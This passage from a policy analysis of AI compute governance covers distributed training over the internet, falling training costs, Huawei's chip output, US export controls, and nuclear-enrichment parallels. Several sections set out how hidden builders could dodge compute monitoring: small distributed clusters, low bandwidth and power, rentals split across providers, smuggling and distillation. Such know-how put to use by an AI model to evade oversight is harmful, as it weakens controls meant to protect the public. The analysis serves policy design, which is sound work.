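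The cheaper runs bring threshold B forward the most. Over one year, the 34 clusters would supply at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of well-spent compute, 16 times as much as the single cluster in the example. Part of the gain comes from using less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. B would come after about 7.3 years instead of 9.8 at threefold progress, 3.5 instead of 4.7 at tenfold, and 2.0 instead of 2.6 at 60-fold. Spending $3.8 billion instead of $31 million would bring it forward by only another half year at tenfold progress.

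The simulator's result for two clusters is more trustworthy than its result for 4,706, because the first is close to what people have already done and the second is a long extrapolation. The largest real run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. According to *Covenant-72B* (2026), participants who needed no permission to join trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. They compressed their updates more than 146-fold, far better than the 16-fold Rahman had originally assumed. But Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters.

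Slow connections can also force a choice between keeping the chips busy and keeping the copies of the model in agreement. In experiments at 100 and 200 megabits per second, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that letting chips compute while they exchanged updates greatly increased their use. An extra averaging step improved the model but made the chips wait. Rahman makes other assumptions that favor the hidden developer, namely that it never runs short of good training text and is willing to risk discovery for two years. Rahman finds that a six-month run would still exceed the thresholds, though the models would be worse.

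Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* is more reassuring. It finds that decentralized training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather frontier-level compute this decade. This shortfall helps only while a dangerous system needs that much compute. If the requirement falls to what a hidden group can already gather, the group doesn't have to catch up with the leading companies.

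Monitoring internet traffic would not expose the builders either. In Rahman's model, a run can pass 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second at each site, less than an average American household connection can carry. With average Chinese connections, the same run would need 38 clusters instead of 34 and cost $34 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, an earlier distributed model whose sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

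A government that looks only for large clusters would miss such a run, but one that tracks individual chips might detect it. The run with 34 clusters needs 544 advanced chips, and somebody has to buy, install and maintain them. How far distributed training brings B forward therefore depends on how the government tracks chips. A complete register of chips would be much harder to evade than a limit on cluster size, although it would have to include the chips that developers already own.

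### Changing the rate

The dates also assume that the compute requirement falls at a constant rate for years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which isn't a measure of training costs but shows how suddenly a trend in AI can change. The requirement could also fall more slowly. Patel and Han measured gains of a little under twofold a year in very small models, and at that rate B would be about 17 years away in the main example.

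AI itself could make training costs fall faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. Developers can use new training methods in their next run without waiting for a new factory. A regime designed for costs that fall threefold each year could then have much less time than its designers expected.

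Limiting compute may slow the algorithmic progress that makes the limits ineffective, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that some innovations require training large models. Barnett would also restrict research directly, and thinks some such restrictions are probably necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months.

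After corresponding with the people who wrote the draft treaty, Rahman assumed that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. If the compute requirement fell tenfold a year until A and only 1.5-fold a year afterwards, the time between A and B would grow from about 4 years to 24. This is probably the best argument for early participation, because a rival that joins can help preserve the conditions that let its participation work. But the rival would have to restrain its researchers as well as its chip owners, and secret research in either country could bring B forward again.

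Delay does damage that governments can't undo later. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and untracked chips as difficult but not impossible to bring back under control. He also warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Some enforcement tools will also take years to build. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own calculations would need 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years to become widespread enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If development started now, the chips would arrive before B in the main example at threefold progress, but after B at tenfold.

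### How far the requirement can fall

Exponential trends end, so the compute needed to train AGI may not keep falling at this rate for a decade. An earlier end to the trend would do little to prevent A. If algorithms stopped improving today, the doubling of the rival's chip supply alone would bring about A in two years. But it could prevent B, which requires the compute needed to fall 50,000-fold. If the fall stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, A would have passed, but training AGI would still take 500 times the compute that the small cluster can supply in a year, and far more than the useful compute in Rahman's largest distributed run. The rival's participation would then remain necessary and could work for as long as governments kept it up.

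Human learning is the main evidence for how little compute AGI training could need. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations a second for around 30 years. It compares this with a hypothetical future model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP and concludes that training could become at least 100,000 times more efficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people.

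Forethought expects the true limit to be lower still. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and the brain had to evolve within the limits of what a body could carry and feed. Allowing for these factors would lower the limit by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, to between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP. Even the upper figure is only 1/2,000 of what the small cluster in the example could perform in a year.

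Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the human comparison has weaknesses. Nobody knows precisely how many operations a brain performs. A newborn also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and the estimate leaves out that evolutionary process. One person masters only a few fields, while AGI would match people in nearly all of them. We can also infer little from a physical limit about how quickly researchers can approach it. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before researchers reach the limit.

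Suppose that 10²⁴ FLOP is the floor. The single cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to do that much computation, so B as originally defined would never arrive. But in Rahman's model, two such clusters joined over the internet could do it within two years, with $1.6 million of hardware. A floor at the human level would therefore protect a government only if the government could also detect a distributed run of about 32 chips.

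## Export controls and Chinese chipmaking

The example in the previous section assumed that China has a million AI chips and that its supply doubles every year. The United States uses export controls to prevent that. The evidence supports the argument's second premise, that controls can limit a rival's chip supply but not end it. China is far behind, however. Huawei, its largest designer of AI chips, will probably produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

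### From lithography machine to working cluster

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon later cut into dies. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so more transistors fit on each die. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (nm). Only ASML makes them, and export controls keep them out of China. Chinese engineers are trying to build their own, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to succeed until after 2030.

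SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older deep ultraviolet machines, which print with 193 nm light. To print finer lines than one exposure allows, its engineers split a dense pattern into several sparser ones and print them in turn, fitting each set of lines into the gaps left by the last. Each round of this technique, called multipatterning, adds exposure, etching and measurement steps. Wafers therefore spend longer in the factory, and a slight misalignment between rounds can ruin the dies.

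JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Huawei Ascend AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TSMC needs about three months for similar processes and gets substantially more working dies from each wafer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

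AI chips suffer more than phone chips from a process with many defects, because their dies are larger. If defects land at random across a wafer, the proportion of dies without one is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² die. Huawei's main 2025 chip had two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably accepted weaker chips so that it could make more of them.

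SMIC seems to have enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Ascend production would need at most 20,000. Other customers also want those wafers, including the AI chip designer Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei is also building its own factories, which could eventually match SMIC's output.

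Memory is now the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Since December 2024, American rules have barred them from selling HBM to China. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before the ban, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

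CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, has only begun to replace these imports. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its HBM is about two generations behind the best.

China is stronger in packaging, the step in which a manufacturer joins processor dies and memory into one chip. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover few of the machines that bond dies. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between its 2026 and 2028 chips, while SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies, a method it calls LogicFolding, but not in AI chips until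 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do this in 2028 with much denser dies.

Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips through a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system due in late 2026 links up to 8,192. Nvidia's 72 chips can all communicate at full speed at once. In Huawei's larger system, messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on how well software arranges the work. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei said it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on its 2025 chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

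Software is another weakness. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA for many years, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature and harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's chip subsidiary says software has become much less of an obstacle over the past 18 months, and DeepSeek has released tools to help developers use Ascend. But leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

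### Huawei's Ascend chips

The table compares Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The speeds are theoretical maximums, and those for the 960 and 970 are based on Huawei's plan to double computing power with each generation.

| Chip | Release | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
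| 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT and 960PR | Early 2027 and third quarter of 2027 | about 1 | – | – |
| 970 | Late 2028 | about 2 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |

Actual performance is lower. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The 950 comes in two versions because HBM is scarce. Huawei puts HBM in the 950DT and gives the 950PR slower memory that Chinese factories can already supply in quantity. The 950PR suits the stage when a model reads a prompt, which needs a lot of calculation but less memory traffic.

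Huawei presented its Ascend 960 chip series at Huawei Connect in Shanghai on September 17, 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company moved up the training version's release by three quarters and admitted it could not meet demand. A new system will link more than 4,000 of the chips for models with up to 10 trillion parameters, according to *Huawei’s newer systems can support models containing 10 trillion parameters* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected in low-precision arithmetic. But an earlier release doesn't increase Huawei's memory supply, so it may not lead to many more chips.

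Huawei executive Eric Xu said later that month that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the claim rests on Huawei's own data and that Xu also said the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand. The claim is plausible mainly because Nvidia sells so little in China, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said its market share had dropped to zero.

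### Output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell about 5.9 million in 2026. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider. In 2026, Huawei's chips will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Within the estimate's uncertainty range, Huawei's total computing power is at most 6% of Nvidia's.

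Epoch AI based the 2026 estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. The last column here applies the speeds above to Epoch's chip counts.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, available in China | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
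| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40% of the year's computing power therefore depends on foreign memory that Huawei can't count on getting again. Chips with Chinese HBM, the kind most useful for training, supply only about 14%.

Huawei's computing output is also growing more slowly than its chip count, because a 950 is slower than a 910C. The Ascends made in 2025 would have equaled about 630,000 H100s if all of them had been 910Cs, but some were older, weaker models. The number of chips will rise by almost 90% in 2026, but computing power might rise by as little as 40%.

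Huawei's entire 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill a little over half of the largest known American data center. Still, if Huawei could use all of these chips for one training run, they would take about 12 days to supply the H100-hours used to train Grok 4. Huawei's output is also slightly larger than the national stock assumed in the previous section's example. China's actual stock must be larger still, since it includes chips from earlier years and imports from Nvidia, so threshold A would come a little sooner than the example suggested.

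### The controls since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered some products made abroad with American technology, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). In October 2023, BIS changed the performance limits for chips and extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. In December 2024, it tightened the equipment rules again and added 140 organizations to its restricted list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The ban on high-bandwidth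 memory (HBM) dates from the same month.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of certain models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

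The US government has reversed course more than once on Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls, but the government banned its export in April 2025. Later that year, the administration said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*).

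Those sales come with conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the total computing power of the exports may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. A laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the country. CFR points out that the H200 is far better for training than anything else available in China and contains HBM3E, a type of memory that Chinese companies may not import separately.

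Although Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, the company has shipped only small batches, worth less than 1% of its data center revenue. Beijing was already pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips when Washington allowed the sales, so American licensing was no longer the only limit on China's supply of this class of chip.

The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers remote access to chips. Chinese companies could previously rent chips in foreign data centers legally, even when they couldn't buy them. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires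 licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the 40% utilization assumed in the earlier example, they could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

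### Four ways around the controls

Smugglers still bring Nvidia's best chips into China, though only in modest quantities, according to The Straits Times. Other chips may have arrived through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used their operations in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licenses. In May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that companies based in China need a license wherever they operate.

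Huawei has gained more from components. According to Epoch AI, it used another company to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024, despite the controls. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies, which provided most of the material for its 2024 and 2025 production.

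Estimates of smuggled memory are much less certain. Epoch AI based one, which it calls highly speculative, on two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sell HBM to China. It assumed their unusually high revenue came from smuggling and converted that revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. But smuggling on that scale would give China 11 million H100-equivalents in one year, more than ten times Huawei's output in 2026.

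Renting American chips remotely may matter more than smuggling them for training the best Chinese models. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies access to American chips. Unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely.

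It is too early to tell how much the November rule will reduce this access. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and operate as one, so a developer might still stay below it by renting from several unconnected providers. Distributed training would let the developer use those chips together, at some loss of efficiency. Unlike smuggled chips, rented ones stay outside China, and the provider can cut off access at any time.

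A Chinese developer can also train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation that chip controls do not prevent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into smaller models.

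The same article estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed to match a model's broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small student models lose some skills much faster than others. A 7-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5%. Students also need their own reinforcement learning to reason across many kinds of tasks. Distillation therefore makes a compute shortage less harmful but doesn't remove the need for chips.

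**Open weights.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it without paying for its training. American companies have released such models, but China now gains little from them because its own are better. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka put the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one about six months behind. Open weights mostly weaken nonproliferation outside China, since a Chinese developer that gains a capability can spread it worldwide by publishing its model.

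### What the three-month lag shows

A three-month lag is surprisingly short for developers with so much less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A follower that had a tenth of the leader's compute and simply waited for training costs to fall would be just over two years behind if costs fell threefold a year, one year if they fell tenfold, and almost seven months if they fell 60-fold.

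Distillation probably explains part of the difference, and training models for the tests may explain another part. The lag also depends on the kind of test. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka compared Kimi with released models, but the leading American companies have stronger ones they haven't released.

The lag is still strong evidence that the controls have not kept China from reaching capabilities soon after American companies sell them to the public. We can infer little from it about Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. If the United States stopped smuggling and remote access, those developers would have to rely more on their existing chips and on Huawei's, and might fall further behind.

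A short lag also doesn't prove that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how well Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap has stayed about the same and that this is why the capability gap has too. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and may well widen, as American companies build data centers with millions of chips each. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

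### Whether controls sped up Chinese substitution

CFR argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should remain. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, takes the opposite view, arguing that the controls have cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars without stopping China. It adds that Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole supply chain shows how hard it is even to slow China down.

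That effort began before the controls. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, four years before the first American restrictions on AI chips. But the controls seem to have sped it up. According to ServerNews, the H20 ban prompted Beijing to take emergency measures and encourage Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. Xu said Chinese chips are slower than imported ones but that customers can be sure of getting them. That gives Huawei a large home market it might otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

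Having more users should also improve Huawei's products. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies used it for demanding work and exposed its faults. Chinese developers now have reason to do the same for Huawei's CANN software, and since they often publish their models, they may share more technical detail with Huawei than American companies share with Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process is under way but still at an early stage.

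For now, extra demand cannot raise Huawei's production much, because the company lacks parts. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. DeepSeek alone plans to use at least 160,000 of these chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production. Controls on finished chips create customers for Huawei, but controls on lithography and memory limit how many it can serve. The controls substantially reduce China's compute today, while the factories and software they encourage will matter more around the end of the decade.

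Selling H200s to China would take customers from Huawei and so might slow China's shift to domestic chips, but it would also give Chinese developers better training chips immediately. A government that wants to delay when China can train a dangerous system has to weigh a larger Chinese stock of chips now against a stronger Chinese chip industry later.

### How fast the chokepoint is decaying

Export controls are quickly losing their effect on China's memory supply but still restrict lithography almost as much as before. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over what Chinese factories can supply to Huawei will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. The total gap in computing power is the product of the two, so it falls only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. These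 figures count only Huawei's Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, which is why the 2026 gap is much wider than the 25-fold gap between the companies' total outputs.

In 2028, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM, roughly eight times as many as in 2026. Much of this would only replace production that now depends on stockpiled foreign HBM. Unless Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory or smuggles in more HBM, its total output would not be much higher in 2028 than in 2026. China's stock of chips would still grow every year, but probably by less than the doubling assumed in the earlier example.

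Growth could be much faster after that. In an optimistic scenario, China makes 18 times as much HBM by the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei's output reaches 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown further by 2030. The American lead in total compute will therefore probably last into the 2030s, though falling training costs will keep reducing the number of chips China needs to reach a given capability.

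## Policing builders inside a state's own territory

The fourth premise is that once a rival's territory holds enough compute to train a dangerous system, only the state governing that territory has the powers to stop builders there. No government is known to have tracked down a hidden training run. The closest evidence comes from uranium enrichment, which outside states have tried to contain for decades, and from China's ban on Bitcoin mining, in which a strong state tried to police computers in its own territory.

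### Powers inside and outside the border

| Task | The state governing the territory | An outside state |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Make owners and sellers register them, search customs and sales records | Track its own exports, follow resellers, photograph large data centers |
| Reading power records | Demand meter readings from utilities | Estimate the consumption of large sites from their substations and cooling equipment |
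| Entering buildings | Search them and seize equipment | Nothing without permission, short of covert action or force |
| Questioning staff | Summon them, protect whistleblowers | Recruit informants, talk to people who travel or emigrate |
| Licensing | Forbid training without a permit | Refuse export licenses and access to its own data centers |
| Prosecuting | Fine, imprison, confiscate | Sanction companies and people, arrest suspects who leave the country |

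Outsiders can learn a good deal about large sites from satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records, as Barnett notes. Small sites are harder to detect. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply that each H100 and its supporting equipment use about 1.3 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 130 megawatts, but 16 chips draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as a small workshop. Foreign analysts wouldn't notice that load, and it wouldn't stand out in the local utility's meter records either, so the police would need another lead, such as a chip sale or an informant.

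The smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues expect foreign intelligence to find has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster that size could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% of capacity, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. Foreign intelligence could therefore already miss a run large enough to produce a recent frontier model, at least if the builder were as efficient as Anthropic.

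Smuggled chips are hard for both sides to trace. Barnett warns that they may be missing from the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would normally use. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases and letting them rent computing power instead, which would keep chips in a few large data centers. Washington can impose such a rule on Nvidia's customers but would need Beijing to impose it on Huawei's.

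People may be easier to track than chips. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. He proposes interviewing them regularly about their work. A foreign intelligence service might notice that a well-known researcher has stopped publishing, but it can't require her to explain why. Interviews would fail if researchers moved to an uncooperative country, or if AI systems took over the research.

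Sanctions work mainly by restricting a target's foreign business. They can seriously hurt a company that needs imported chips, foreign customers or overseas data centers, but they have much less effect on a group that already has its chips and sells nothing abroad.

### When centrifuges became easy to build

Uranium enrichment is the best historical test of what happens when a dangerous technology gets cheaper. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium gas at very high speed, pressing the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward the wall. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect many in stages.

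*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) compares the centrifuge with gaseous diffusion, the older method of enriching uranium. Each centrifuge stage changes the ratio of the two uranium isotopes by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, compared with at most 1.004 for a diffusion stage. Even early centrifuges therefore reach weapons-grade uranium in only 30 to 40 stages.

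The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it for perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces this comparison from an article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser.

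Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. The design stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing improved. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

He based this on the history of 21 centrifuge programs and on interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states with enrichment facilities built them without outside help, a slightly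 different count. Jenkins was Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

American officials had anticipated this. In 1954, US occupation authorities in West Germany rejected a Brazilian request to buy centrifuges from a German firm, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, an American research group. A contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission later concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult to build", according to the archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The contractor thought even a relatively underdeveloped country could build one, though help from a more experienced country would save time.

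Centrifuges also became easy to hide. A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, similar to a food services building, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant operate below atmospheric pressure, so little gas leaks out. Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect these leaks from more than a few kilometers away, so inspectors have to know where to look.

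Outsiders have therefore been poor at finding secret programs. Iran ran a secret nuclear program for more than 15 years before non-government sources exposed it in 2002. Exposing the program didn't stop it. The UN Security Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but Iran was still installing centrifuges two years later.

Yet most countries that learned to make centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that these countries probably valued their economic and security ties more than a bomb, and that international norms also mattered. He therefore wants nonproliferation policy to concentrate on why states seek weapons. This strongly supports the view that lasting nonproliferation depends on states restraining themselves. But in these cases the government itself would have built the weapon, so they are weaker evidence of how well governments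 restrain other people.

### What denial achieved

Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. As Jenkins explains, they force states to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time fixing problems, and they limit access to the most efficient designs. Denying states technology has also closed off other routes to a bomb. In 1975 and 1976, South Korea and Pakistan tried to buy large French plants for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, but neither deal went through. Pakistan made the material for its first bomb with centrifuges instead.

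Iraq shows how much a lack of expertise can slow a program. It started work on centrifuges in 1987 with an inefficient, decades-old American design and soon had trouble making the parts and running test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Iraq then turned to the German company H+H. With help from German engineers, it tested a better machine just before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

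The broader record of bomb programs seems to contradict Kemp's claim that the technology became easy. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious national attempts to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years. Iran's outcome was still uncertain.

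But Hymans doesn't credit export controls with the slowdown. He notes that they were so feeble until the early 1990s that neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew about Iraq's huge program until after the Gulf War. Most of the later attempts took place in developing countries whose leaders overruled their scientists and promoted loyal people over competent ones. Iraq spent about $1 billion without producing any highly enriched uranium. Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that weak institutions held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

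Neither explanation suggests that denial would work for long against China. Hymans writes that China tested its first bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of schedule, even though it was poor and diplomatically isolated. He credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the experts from political interference. China is now far richer, and its AI developers have stayed within months of the best publicly available American models despite the chip controls. They don't appear to have the kind of mismanagement that ruined Iraq's program.

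### A Malaysian factory and Resolution 1540

Private smugglers have also spread nuclear technology, sometimes from countries whose governments did not know about it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for the enrichment company Urenco. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment plant, then sold designs and parts to Iran and Libya through a loose network of middlemen.

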